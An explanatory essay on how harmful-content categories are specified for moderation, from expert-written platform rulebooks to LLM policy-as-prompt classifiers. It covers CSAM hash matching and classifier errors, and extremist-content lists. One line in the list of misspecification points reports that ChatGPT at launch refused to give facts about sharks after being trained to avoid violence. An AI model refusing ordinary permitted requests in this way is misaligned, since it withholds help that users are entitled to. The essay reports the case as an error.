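# What is lost when harmful categories are specified without expert judgment

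## How harmful categories are defined, and who defines them

Online platforms and AI developers run systems that detect, remove or refuse harmful material, such as terrorist propaganda, images of child abuse or instructions for making a weapon. Each such class of content or requests is a harm category. Its specification is everything that determines what it covers: the written definition, its exceptions, the examples, the labels that people or machines give those examples, and the score at which the system acts. On the large platforms, experts in particular harms came to supply much of the specification. Since about 2023, a large language model, a program that has learned to read and write from vast amounts of text, can supply most of it instead, working from a written policy or just the name of a topic. This saves a great deal of labour, but it also makes it easier to produce a misspecification,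 a gap between what the specification picks out and the harm it was meant to pick out.

In March 2019 Facebook banned praise and support for white nationalism and white separatism. The company already banned white supremacy but had allowed the other two because, as Facebook's *Standing Against Hate* (2019) explains, its staff had been thinking about nationalism in general, including American pride and Basque separatism. Three months of conversations with academics and civil-society groups who knew the field changed their minds. Motherboard, VICE's technology site, reported that Facebook consulted more than 20 outsiders, that roughly three dozen employees worked on the change, and that an internal meeting, the Content Standards Forum, adopted it. A few of the outsiders did not think the two ideologies were inherently hateful.

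A developer who builds a chatbot on Amazon's cloud service can define a forbidden category in a minute. The AWS manual page *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* describes a form with a name, a definition of at most 200 characters and, optionally, up to five sample phrases. AWS advises developers not to write exceptions into the definition. One sentence is probably enough for AWS's own example, a bank that does not want its assistant to discuss investments. But the form also accepts topics that raise questions it has no room to address, such as whether white nationalism belongs with Basque separatism or with white supremacy, a question on which Facebook spent three months.

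The comparison makes Facebook look slightly better than it was. Until it changed its policy, Facebook trained moderators with slides that defined white nationalism in words taken from Wikipedia, as VICE's 2018 investigation *The Impossible Job* found. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a civil rights group that lobbied for the change, also complained about this. Facebook had a large policy department but consulted widely only after outsiders objected in public, so the practice of defining harmful categories without experts predates language models.

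### How platform rulebooks grew

The earliest rulebooks were short, and the people who applied them were not specialists. In the summer of 2006, a team of ten reviewed the videos that YouTube's users had flagged. According to Type Investigations (2016), they worked from a single sheet of paper that listed what to remove, which was animal abuse, blood, visible nudity and pornography. By the autumn, YouTube's lawyer and its heads of policy and support had turned the sheet into a booklet of about six pages, which the team kept marking up. Facebook also had a single page of rules when Dave Willner, later its head of content policy, arrived in 2008. He remembered it covering child abuse, animal abuse and Hitler, with an instruction to take down anything that made the reviewer feel bad. According to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*, Willner and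 about a dozen colleagues were still using that page in 2010, but Type Investigations dates Facebook's first long draft, of 15,000 words, to 2009.

The rules grew long because the company wanted consistency. Facebook had tried letting moderators use their own judgment, Willner told VICE, but when it compared the answers of two moderators who could not see each other's work, they often disagreed. So the policy staff broke each category into criteria that a reviewer could check without deciding whether a post was hateful. By 2018 the policy team was spread over 11 offices, according to Bickert (2018), in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*. Monika Bickert, who led the team, had been a criminal prosecutor, and its members included a former rape crisis counsellor, a human rights lawyer and an academic who had spent her career studying hate organisations.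 More than 7,500 reviewers applied the team's rules. The guidelines that Facebook published in April 2018 ran to 27 pages and defined more than 20 offences, according to Bateyko (2018), in *Week in Review*. An employee later leaked more than 1,400 pages of internal material to the New York Times, whose report the New Straits Times (2019) carried.

*Policy Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), treats this kind of growth as typical. Small platforms rely on generalists to both write and apply the rules. Very large ones separate the two jobs, and both writers and reviewers then tend to specialise in particular harms, languages or countries. Even so, VICE found that Facebook's moderators were typically not experts in any field, which is why the company gave them formulas to follow. A specialist decided once what a threat or a slur looks like, and thousands of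 moderators without that training used the long rulebook to apply the decision repeatedly.

### From a policy to a decision

In the conventional process, people do the work at nearly every step. Policy staff write the rule and then longer labelling instructions. Experts or trained annotators use those instructions to label many real posts. The company trains its reviewers on the same rules and retests them periodically. Engineers use the labelled posts to train a classifier, a model that assigns content to a category, usually with a score. They also choose the threshold above which the system removes a post or sends it to a person. Audits and appeals come last. Facebook audited its reviewers' decisions every week, Bickert wrote, and in 2018 it began letting users appeal the removal of individual posts for nudity, hate speech or graphic violence. A person reviewed every appeal, typically within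 24 hours.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García et al., 2025), a paper from Spotify, describes two problems with this sequence. Annotators disagree about the same post, and relabelling old examples after a policy change is often impractical. In a talk published in *Transcript* (Iyer, 2024), Willner, who had by then also run trust and safety at OpenAI, argued that a conventional classifier inherits human labellers' mistakes because it only predicts what they would have done. Willner added that it needs thousands or tens of thousands of new examples after every policy change, so it usually lags behind the written rule.

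The newer sequence drops most of these steps. A developer writes a policy, or just names a topic, and gives it to a language model. If the system needs examples, the model writes them. The model then labels them, and the developer deploys either the model itself or a smaller classifier trained on its labels. Palla and colleagues use the term policy-as-prompt for the variant in which the model receives the written policy along with the content and classifies the content by that policy. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard for this use. A rule change takes effect as soon as somebody edits the policy text.

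Willner made a strong case for the change. A human reviewer can work from perhaps five or six pages of policy while making a thousand decisions a day. Reviewers get bored and tired, some of the material traumatises them, and at Airbnb's outsourced safety teams they stayed about nine months on average. A model can take in hundreds of pages for a single decision. Within a week or two of getting access to GPT-4, Willner and a couple of engineers had it matching Willner's own decisions more than 90% of the time. But Just Security pointed out that in OpenAI's own 2023 comparison, GPT-4 did about as well as lightly trained moderators and worse than experienced, well-trained ones. That model is now several generations old, so the ranking may no longer hold. Reaching 90% also depended on Willner, who had written such policies for over a decade, supplying the answers the model had to match.

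Palla and colleagues make the same point in general terms. To find out whether a model applies a policy as intended, a team often has to compare the model's decisions with human labels or expert judgments, which the new sequence allows it to skip. They also cite experiments in which switching from paragraphs to bullet points, or changing capitalisation, altered how well a model performed. In the older sequence, the large number of labelled examples averaged out some misreadings of the policy, but a prompt does not average them out.

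Companies are adopting the new methods anyway. Meta, Facebook's parent company, is moving review work from people to language models. In April 2020, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that platforms' use of automated moderation during the pandemic must be temporary. Writing for the same group, York and McSherry (2026) conceded in the title of *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that the change was not temporary.

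Willner would object to putting so much weight on definitions. In the 2024 talk he compared debates about platform rules to a nuclear plant's board arguing over the colour of the bicycle shed. Everyone has values, so everyone joins in, while the real failure is in sorting posts correctly. Hardly anybody wants Facebook to delete breastfeeding photographs, or a slur that members of a group use among themselves, but these are hard to recognise across billions of posts. He is right about many moderation failures, but the slur example also shows why definitions matter. To recognise the harmless use, a reviewer must know who belongs to the group and whom they are addressing, and a specification that leaves this out will fail however carefully anyone applies it. Willner also expected better sorting to make the content of the rules matter more. Human reviewers sometimes soften the effect of a bad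 rule by ignoring it. One former screener at a large video platform told Type Investigations of quietly removing blackface videos that the policy of the time allowed, which a model that follows its instructions closely would have left up.

### What the experts know

"Expertise" covers several kinds of knowledge here, and a person who has one of them often lacks the others.

Legal knowledge is the easiest to check because the rule can be compared with a statute. Berkman Klein Center's *Inside Facebook’s Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech* (2018) describes a leaked slide in which Facebook told its moderators that any post degrading an entire religion breaks Indian law and should be flagged for removal. Chinmayi Arun, a legal scholar, found that the slide was apparently wrong, because Indian law prohibits blasphemy only under certain conditions, such as when the speaker intends to inflame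 violence. The mistake would have suppressed a good deal of lawful speech in a country of more than a billion people.

Scientific knowledge matters most where the harm depends on technical detail. A virologist can tell which steps of a laboratory method are in any textbook and which one is hard, and therefore which refusals would hinder an attacker rather than only annoy a student. Clinical knowledge concerns what happens to a person after the system has acted. Facebook's policy staff once held a discussion at a Content Standards Forum about posts in which users admit to an eating disorder without giving explicit detail. Removing such a post may protect some readers but also cut its author off from help, and a lawyer is poorly placed to weigh these effects.

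A global rulebook most easily loses linguistic and regional knowledge. When Facebook first outsourced the review of nudity to India, its rules banned a list of specific things and anything else "sexually explicit". Willner recalled that the moderators promptly began removing photographs of people kissing and holding hands, because the phrase meant something different to them than it did in California. Facebook's automated systems had a related gap in 2018, when the company lacked the training data to detect hate speech very effectively outside English and Portuguese.

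Knowledge of how offenders behave is less visible in a written definition, although platforms rely on it heavily. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) compared the published rules of social media platforms and found that the rules dealt even more with what users do, such as harassing or spamming, than with what they post. Judging white nationalism required this kind of knowledge. "I'm not a racist, I'm a nationalist" is literally a denial, but Ulrick Casseus, Facebook's specialist on hate groups, told Motherboard that the people who kept saying it also kept engaging in hateful speech and conduct, and that the phrase was an attempt to make the movement look normal. The historian Ibram X. Kendi traced the tactic to the Jim Crow era, when white supremacists presented themselves as separatists. Nobody could learn this from a dictionary definition of nationalism or from the Wikipedia sentence on Facebook's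 slides.

### Six points where misspecification enters

A category's specification can fail to match the harm it is meant to cover at any stage, from the first decision to have the category to the latest revision of its rules. Most of the following cases come from the years when humans did the reviewing.

1. *Choice of category.* A video platform told its screeners to remove footage of drug-related killings in Mexico but to keep footage of political killings in Syria and Russia, a division that one screener found indefensible.
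2. *Wording of the boundary.* Facebook's rules protected women but not "women drivers", because drivers were not a protected group, so attacks on the latter stayed up until the company changed the rule.
3. *Examples.* OpenAI had taught ChatGPT to avoid planning or graphically describing violence, and at launch the model would not give users facts about sharks.
4. *Labels.* Reviewers in India passed a video of a fight because they took the fighters for adults, and a reviewer in California, who saw children, had it removed.
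5. *Threshold and test.* A hate-speech classifier can pass a test made up of English and Portuguese posts and still miss most of the abuse in Burmese.
6. *Later revision.* Facebook altered its hate-speech training slides more than 20 times in five months, and a classifier that had learned from the earlier labels went on enforcing the earlier rules.

Automation affects these points unequally. It shortens the delay in the last one from months to minutes. It makes the wording matter more, since the text now has to convey what the labelled examples used to convey. And if one model writes the examples, labels them and labels the test, a single misunderstanding can affect three of the six points with no one involved who might notice it.

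### Precision, recall and agreement

Two standard measures describe how well a classifier does. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. If TP is the number of harmful items it flags, FP the number of harmless items it flags (false positives) and FN the number of harmful items it misses, then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

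recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose 100 posts out of 10,000 are harmful, and a classifier flags 150 posts, 90 of them harmful. Its precision is 90/150, or 60%, and its recall is 90/100, or 90%. If the engineers raise the threshold, the classifier might flag only 60 posts, 57 of them harmful. Precision would then rise to 95% and recall would fall to 57%. Which setting is better depends on how much harm results from missing a harmful post and from wrongly removing a harmless one, and these harms differ between spam and death threats, for example.

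Facebook reported in 2018 that, of the posts it removed, software had found 96% of those with adult nudity and 38% of those with hate speech before users did. Like many published figures, these don't measure how much harmful content stayed up or how many removals were mistakes.

Both measures also assume that somebody knows which posts are actually harmful. In practice, testers rely on reference labels, the decisions that count as correct in the test, and any gap in the specification carries over into those labels. Facebook's 2019 ban covered only explicit white nationalism. The company left out coded expressions for the time being, partly because they are harder to detect and remove. David Brody, an attorney with the Lawyers' Committee, suspected that the company wrote its policies so that it could "pretend" hard-to-enforce content "doesn't exist". If the 10,000 posts in the example contain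 50 coded ones in addition to the 100 explicit ones, and the classifier flags none of the coded ones, recall is still 90% against labels that follow the policy. Measured against the harm the policy was meant to address, recall is 90/150, or 60%.

Testers usually judge the quality of reference labels by how often two labellers independently reach the same decision. The raw percentage can mislead when harm is rare. Two people who each flag one post in a hundred at random will agree on about 98% of posts, nearly always because both have passed a harmless one. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for chance agreement and would give these two labellers a score of about zero. It is calculated as (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance.

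When two labellers give opposite answers to the same question, one of them must be wrong, so low agreement is a sign of error. Willner described an exercise at Facebook in which 12 full-time employees, each with a year's experience of reporting child abuse images to the authorities, separately decided which images to report. They agreed only about 40% of the time, which suggests that experience alone does not make labellers reliable.

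High agreement between labellers proves much less, because labellers who share an instruction share its errors, and a detailed rulebook is meant to make them answer alike. Moderators who followed the slide on Indian blasphemy law would all have flagged the same posts, with a kappa close to 1, and been wrong about the law. Language models make this kind of agreement easy to get, because copies of one model given the same policy will mostly agree, and different models trained on much the same text may well share a misconception. Willner saw an advantage in this, because a model's biases are stable, so engineers can study and correct them, whereas those of a workforce change every nine months. But somebody has to recognise the bias first. The error about India was discovered because an employee leaked the slides and a scholar who knew the law read them.

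## Child sexual abuse material: from verified image lists to automated judgment

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which US law still calls child pornography, probably has the most carefully checked specification of any harm category. A statute defines it, trained people examine images one at a time, and software then searches for copies of the images they have confirmed. US federal law bans images of anyone under 18 engaged in sexually explicit conduct. Much of this definition is easy to apply, but it also covers "lascivious exhibition". The law does not treat every picture of an unclothed child as lascivious, so somebody has to distinguish criminal images from family or medical photographs.

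In *United States v. Wilson*, a federal appeals court opinion, Judge Marsha Berzon (2021) described how Google used hash matching to detect child sexual abuse material. Lawyers trained a team of employees on the statutory definition. An employee looked at each image and, if it met the definition, gave it one of four grades that the industry had agreed on, based on whether the child had reached puberty and whether the image showed a sexual act or lascivious exhibition. Google's software then computed a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file, and added it to a list. The software compared the hash of each user upload with those on the list.

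The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, does similar work for the whole industry. It runs the CyberTipline, to which US companies must report apparent CSAM once they know of it. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts labelled more than 14.6 million files that year, noting the type of content and the child's approximate age. They review a file at least three times before NCMEC adds the file's hash to the list it shares with companies. Repeated review makes sense given how often Willner's experienced colleagues at Facebook disagreed about which images to report. At the end of 2025 the list held over 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies used it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, also has analysts grade images and shares hashes of those they confirm as CSAM.

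The method lets a company reuse one expert decision many times. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over 20 years. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted in 2025 were unique, as were only 28% of the videos. Each automatic match spares an analyst from viewing the same abuse again. Context also matters less than it does for the shared hash lists of terrorist content, because a copy of a confirmed CSAM image is nearly always illegal, whoever posts it.

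A verified list deals best with examples and labels, of the six points where misspecification enters, because a trained person has looked at every item. The list doesn't set the threshold for a match. Google matches "identical or similar" material, and in any system that accepts similar files, someone has to choose how similar they must be.

### Images that nobody has checked

A list of known images cannot identify new ones, which are often the most urgent because the child may still be in danger. Generative AI adds to the problem by producing more new images. IWF (2026) found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. NCMEC has categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated since 2023, a small number compared with the 77.1 million files it has labelled in total.

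Companies therefore also use classifiers, which can score images that nobody has reviewed. A hash match normally means a trained person has already judged the picture, whereas a high classifier score means only that the picture resembles others that people have judged.

The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes the best-known error of this kind. On a Friday night in February 2021, Mark, a father in San Francisco, noticed that his son had a painful genital swelling and photographed it to track its progress. His wife booked an emergency video consultation for the next morning, and a nurse asked for photographs for the doctor to review beforehand. Google's software flagged a picture as child abuse. The same thing happened to a father in Houston.

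The classifier had only the picture. Google's procedure also called for a human moderator to check flagged pictures, so a person probably made the mistake too. That moderator could see the photograph but knew nothing of the nurse's request or the child's symptoms. Google told the newspaper that a later search of the account had found a video it also considered a problem, and that its reviewers had not noticed a rash or redness. Training in the statute helps little with such a picture, because whether a swelling is visible in a phone photograph is a clinical question, and a doctor would normally ask about the symptoms before answering it.

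Google reported both fathers, and local police investigated them. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Google employees also looked through Mark's entire collection of family photographs. Both police departments, which could ask questions and gather context that Google's reviewers lacked, cleared the men. Mark sent Google the San Francisco police's finding that there was "no crime committed", but the company refused to hear his appeal or restore his account. Gizmodo's *Google Flagged Parents’ Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse* described both men's accounts as permanently deactivated.

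In October 2022 Google defended its system in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, writing that it kept "an incredibly low false positive rate" by using confirmed CSAM to find identical or similar files, and that a member of its child safety team reviews appeals. This is a good argument for hash matching but has little bearing on the fathers' case, since a photograph taken that evening could not have been on any list. Google had disabled 270,487 accounts between January 2020 and June 2022. Two publicised mistakes among that many accounts don't show whether the error rate is high or low, because most people who lose an account over an allegation like this have reason to keep quiet.

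### Why a US court asked whether anyone had looked

A reviewer saw Mark's picture without its context. Nobody at Google looked at Luke Wilson's files, and an appeals court overturned his conviction even though the software had apparently matched the files correctly.

On 4 June 2015, Google's software matched four of Wilson's email attachments to hashes on its list and automatically sent a report to NCMEC. The report included each image's grade but no description. NCMEC added the approximate location of Wilson's internet addresses and forwarded the report to a police task force in San Diego, also without opening the files. An agent there opened all four without a warrant, judged them to be child pornography, and described them in detail to obtain a warrant for Wilson's email account. Later searches found thousands more images. A trial court sentenced Wilson to 11 years in prison.

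The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company has already searched something, the police may repeat that search without a warrant but not go beyond it. The appeal therefore depended on what Google's search had consisted of. The government argued that the agent had learned nothing new, because Google employees had already seen and classified the same images. It compared the automated scan to a full-colour, high-definition view.

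Berzon disagreed. No one at Google had opened Wilson's files, and a grade gave only the child's general age and the general kind of act. As far as the record showed, Google kept hashes but no images and could not name the employee who had graded the originals, so nobody there could have told the agent what the pictures contained. The government also had not proved that the earlier images were exact duplicates of Wilson's. Berzon compared the grades to the labels on boxes of film in a 1980 Supreme Court case. The recipients in that case had read the labels without screening the films, and the Court found that the FBI needed a warrant to screen them.

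The ruling did not forbid hash matching. The judges thought the police might have obtained a warrant without describing the images if they had given more information about Google's screening process. The government had only a two-page declaration from a Google manager, which did not describe the content of the employees' training or how the software assigned hashes.

Other judges have disagreed. In 2020 a California state appeals court upheld the search of the same four images, and Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit’s Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment* (2021) described a growing tension among federal appeals courts. The disagreement depends partly on how far a match can substitute for viewing the file. If matches are almost never wrong, making the police wait for a warrant seems to protect little. The San Diego task force now waits for a warrant anyway when the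 company has not viewed the images. But Amazon has since shown that some systems' matches are nearly always wrong.

### A million reports from Amazon

In 2025 the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports. More than a million came from a single Amazon account, which the company had set up to report what it found when scanning public web data intended for training its AI models. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson said that the scanner compared files with hashes of known abuse images of real victims. It used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, which produced many false positives.

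Amazon later had people check the results. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) reported that reviewers had confirmed 4,376 of 1,098,047 reports as CSAM and that the company had retracted the other 1,093,671. The precision of the scan was therefore about 0.4%.

A low error rate was enough to produce this result. Amazon scanned billions of items. If that means at least two billion, the software wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,800, but reviewers confirmed fewer than one in 450,000, so false flags far outnumbered confirmed ones. The same can happen with any detector that searches an enormous collection for something very rare.

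Amazon had chosen a loose threshold for scanning training data, where wrongly discarding a web picture does it almost no harm, so its figure doesn't mean that all hash matching is this unreliable. A mistake is much more harmful in Amazon Photos, its service for storing customers' pictures, as the fathers' case shows. Human reviewers verify the matches there, and in 2025 Amazon reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts on the service. The training-data scan became a problem when Amazon passed its unchecked matches to a system that exists to start criminal investigations.

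The reports also distorted public statistics. NCMEC linked 1.5 million reports to generative AI in 2025, and more than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon. In a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, a researcher recalled wondering what some 380,000 such reports from Amazon could mean, since they did not have to be about AI-generated images. The news that they were hash matches to known abuse images seemed to explain them. Amazon's later review showed that this explanation was also wrong for nearly all of them. Neither the public nor NCMEC could find this out until people opened the files.

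### What investigators could use

A report can identify an image correctly and still be useless to the police. In March 2026, NCMEC answered Senator Grassley's questions about report quality with complaints about eight companies, which together had sent 81% of the previous year's reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee summarised these complaints in *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). NCMEC said investigators could not act on any of Amazon's roughly one million reports because they contained no location or suspect. Many of the other complaints were also about missing information rather than misjudged content.

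The companies answered that spring, and the Senate Judiciary Committee summarised their replies in *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*. NCMEC reported on further changes in August, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). The results for the companies other than Amazon and Meta were as follows.

| Company | Reports in 2025, by NCMEC's count | NCMEC's main complaint | Company's reply or later change |
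|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | over 3.6 million | Routinely sent content unrelated to child exploitation | Cut such reports significantly and began biweekly talks with NCMEC |
| Snapchat | over 752,000 | Police found over 80% of the reports they gave feedback on unusable | Added chat history and evidence that the offender knew the child's age |
| Discord | nearly 490,000 | Omitted account and location details; sent adult and gore content | Told reviewers to report only attachments that may be CSAM; added account details |
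| xAI | over 135,000 | Over 90% initially unusable for lack of user information | Resubmitted all past reports with fuller information |
| Grindr | over 111,000 | Only 4% gave any location | Resubmitted about 7,000 reports and promised some 54,000 more |
| Roblox | over 65,000 | Did not identify the child victim in reports about chats | Improved victim identification and trained staff |

Meta, which sent nearly 11 million reports, objected most strongly. NCMEC had criticised duplicates, violent content with no link to child exploitation, and false positives from a classifier meant to detect minors who claim to be adults. Meta (2026) called this account incomplete. It admitted to a temporary surge of duplicates in mid-2025, after it expanded its scanning of Instagram, and traced the violent content to a fault in how its systems bundled files. It said it had fixed both problems. Meta also found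 that a coding mistake at NCMEC had sent lower-priority reports straight to the police task forces, although the two organisations had agreed that this should not happen. Correcting the mistake cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by about 45%.

The age classifier caused investigators a problem similar to the one in Wilson's case. It predicts a user's age from profile details, activity and interactions, and Meta reported some users as likely minors who had given their age as 18 or over. Police told Meta that these reports did not explain why it thought the users were likely minors, so they could not get a judge's permission to request its records. Meta rewrote the explanation in March 2025, added users' profile text, and began to include at least 30 messages of conversation in case the user had mentioned their real age. An investigator can show a judge a message in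 which a child gives their age without having to explain the classifier's prediction. In December 2025 Meta also began marking reports in which only the classifier suggested a minor.

Meta still relies on specialists to help specify what its software should detect. It employs former child-exploitation prosecutors and FBI investigators to track changes in offenders' behaviour, including new coded language, and uses their findings in the software.

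The rules give companies more reason to report too much than too little. A company that knowingly fails to report faces a fine. But McNulty, a witness from NCMEC, testified in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta that the law lets companies choose what information to include, according to the legal news service MLex. McNulty also described a "severe decline" in the quality and quantity of reports in 2024, followed by improvement. Meta attributes much of the fall in its own numbers that year to its work with NCMEC to group copies of viral material into single reports.

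By August 2026, all eight companies had significantly improved, according to NCMEC. Grassley's office credits the senator's inquiry, though Meta had made several of its changes before the inquiry opened. Amazon now has people confirm detections from the public web before it reports them, a step it had previously left out.

### Who may hold the examples

Outside researchers can't run a check like Amazon's. To measure a classifier's precision and recall, a tester needs reliably labelled images, including many that really are CSAM. US law makes possessing such images a crime, with no general exception for research, and possession was one of the two offences for which Wilson received 11 years. The ban protects victims. NCMEC's *Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that each new sharing of an image traumatises the victim again. But the ban also forces the public to trust companies' claims about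 accuracy, such as Google's "incredibly low" error rate. Hash lists let a company look for known images, but a researcher can't use hashes to train a classifier or to check whether an analyst graded an image correctly.

The ban also limits tests of image generators. Amazon says it knows of no case in which its models produced CSAM. A tester who deliberately got one of them to do so might have committed a crime by creating the image.

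In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the IWF, to test whether a model can generate abuse images. Only approved bodies could run these tests. The amendment covers what models can produce, so it would not by itself give academics a labelled collection for testing detectors like Google's.

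Scarce data can even affect where the category's boundaries are drawn. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) built small classifiers that screen the text prompts people send to language models. They trained them by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's decisions. The larger model, Llama Guard 3, labelled about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. The team started with the 12 hazards in AILuminate, a public standard that lists child sexual exploitation separately, and merged them into seven categories, partly because public data on some hazards were "too thin to sustain a class". They put child sexual abuse in the same category as other sexual crimes and sexually explicit content.

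No child-protection expert would put CSAM in the same category as adult pornography. A company that learns of apparent CSAM is legally required to report it, but this duty doesn't cover adult pornography. The paper specifies that child abuse should always count as maximum severity, but the classifier outputs only a category code and a score, so a user can't tell which of the merged hazards triggered it. On 300 test prompts in the merged category, Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.73, and the best of the small models reached 0.66. These figures don't show how many of the prompts about children any of the models caught.

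The paper does not explain why the public data were so thin. The ban on possessing images is at most part of the reason, since these were text prompts. The results show how much a category's boundary can matter. The team had broadened another category, harmful advice, beyond the standard's definition, and every model did badly on it, from a network with 4 million parameters to the teacher with 8 billion. They blamed the broader definition and proposed returning to the standard's. That would mean rewriting a sentence and relabelling prompts they already had, but separating child abuse from adult material again would take more examples than the public datasets contained.

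## Extremism: lists, words and missing context

With extremist material, unlike child abuse imagery, it matters a great deal who posts a file and why. An Islamic State execution video is recruitment material when a supporter posts it, but it may be evidence when an investigator does. Governments have never agreed on a definition of terrorism, so platforms usually start with a list of people and groups and then write rules about what users may say about them.

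### Starting from a list

Meta keeps a list of dangerous organisations and individuals and bans them from its platforms. The top tier draws on three US government lists, which cover foreign terrorist organisations, "specially designated global terrorists" and drug kingpins. Meta's staff add hate groups, other criminal organisations and the perpetrators of mass attacks. These details come from the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, a 2024 opinion about an Arabic word usually translated as "martyr". The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation and is paid for by a trust that Meta funds. Meta designated fewer than 1,000 entities in 2022, and criminal groups were the largest category. It won't publish the list, partly because some groups have sued after discovering they were on it.

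Until December 2023 Meta banned "praise, substantive support, or representation" of anyone on the list. Users could report on, condemn or neutrally discuss a listed group, but they had to make their intention clear, and Meta removed ambiguous posts by default. It then replaced the ban on praise with bans on glorifying a group's violence and on "unclear references", such as an uncaptioned photograph of a listed person.

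US law may not require platforms to remove praise of listed groups. EFF, a digital rights group, described a disagreement among lawyers. Scott Anderson of Lawfare, a legal publication, saw a potential legal risk in giving a listed group an account, while Faiza Patel and Mary Pat Dwyer of the Brennan Center for Justice argued that platforms do not have to remove other people's positive comments about such a group.

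A list built from government lists also reflects those governments' priorities. When the Associated Press investigated Facebook's Arabic moderation (MPR News, *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*, 2021), Hamas was governing Gaza and Hezbollah held seats in Lebanon's parliament, so people in both places could hardly discuss local politics without naming a listed group. Getting off the list is difficult. Meta will not consider removing anyone who is still on one of the three US lists, even if they have given up violence, according to its reply to the Board, *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*. Meta used its delisting process fewer than ten times in 2022.

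The industry's shared database had a similar bias. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its members share hashes of terrorist images and videos, and each company applies its own rules to matches. In its early years the database largely covered groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list, which names mainly the Taliban, al-Qaeda, Islamic State and their associates. Far-right attackers often don't belong to any organisation that a government could list. After a gunman livestreamed the murder of worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, GIFCT began adding footage from such attacks, and in 2021 it extended the database to attackers' manifestos.

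### Evidence from Syria

In the summer of 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos. By August it had removed thousands of videos documenting the Syrian war, along with some entire channels. Many of the videos came from activists, local news agencies and monitoring groups. The Syrian Archive, a project that preserves and verifies such footage for use in future trials, was among those that warned about the removals. YouTube restored many of the videos after complaints.

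The software may have classified the images correctly, since many of the videos did show killings, bombings or armed men under a group's flag. A monitoring group may repost an extremist group's own film to identify the killers or the place. YouTube's rules allowed violent footage with a documentary purpose but relied on uploaders to explain that purpose, and someone filming an air strike may add only a date and the name of a town. A specialist in the war would check who ran the channel, what else it had posted and whether other footage confirmed the location. Hash matching can't distinguish propaganda from evidence either, because both may be the same file.

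Reports from users are a poor substitute for this knowledge. Syrian journalists and activists complained that "electronic armies" supporting President Bashar Assad flagged dissidents' posts to get Facebook to remove them, according to MPR News. A wrongful removal can also do lasting damage. In August 2017 the International Criminal Court relied heavily on videos of killings from social media when it issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli. If the person who filmed such a video has died or lost the original, the platform may hold the only copy.

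### What the 77% figure measured

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed internal company documents. According to MPR News, one showed that moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. Published accounts disagree about what this figure measured, and York and McSherry attribute the errors to Facebook's detection algorithms.

The documents contain evidence that both AI filters and human moderators caused errors. One attributed "a lot of false positives" to over-reliance on the filters. The moderators were largely unskilled, and most were Moroccans trying to follow some 30 Arabic dialects, at times with Google Translate. The two sources of error are hard to separate because Meta trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions.

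It is also unclear what the 77% is a percentage of. Read literally, the sentence about moderators means that they flagged 77% of the harmless posts they saw. More plausibly, 77% of the posts they flagged were harmless, a precision of 23%. Suppose moderators look at 1,000 harmless posts and 50 terrorist ones, and correctly flag 30 of the 50. On the literal reading, they also flag 770 harmless posts, and their precision is below 4%. On the other reading, they flag about 100 harmless posts.

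Neither account gives the size of the sample, the countries it came from or who decided that the posts were inoffensive. ISD, a research group that helped Politico review the documents, dates them to late 2020 in *The Facebook Papers* (2021), so the figure can't describe the removals that Palestinians complained about during the Gaza war of May 2021. During that war, Instagram briefly banned the hashtag #AlAqsa because it had confused the mosque in Jerusalem, Islam's third-holiest site, with a terrorist group.

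Other evidence also suggests a high error rate. According to Facebook's documents, nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that went to appeal were errors, although people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, collected 448 deleted Arabic posts from users, most of them about the Palestine-Israel conflict, and had ten other Arab users judge each one. About 60% of the judgments were that the post broke none of Facebook's published standards. The users who supplied the posts chose which ones to submit, so this isn't an error rate for Facebook as a whole. But 71% of the judgments were that the post should have stayed up, so in at least a tenth of them the annotator thought a post broke the rules and still would not have removed it, a disagreement with the rules that better enforcement could not settle.

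The leaked documents also described harmful posts that Facebook missed. In India, moderators never flagged anti-Muslim hate speech from a Hindu nationalist group linked to Prime Minister Narendra Modi, because Facebook lacked moderators who knew Hindi and Bengali and filters that worked in those languages.

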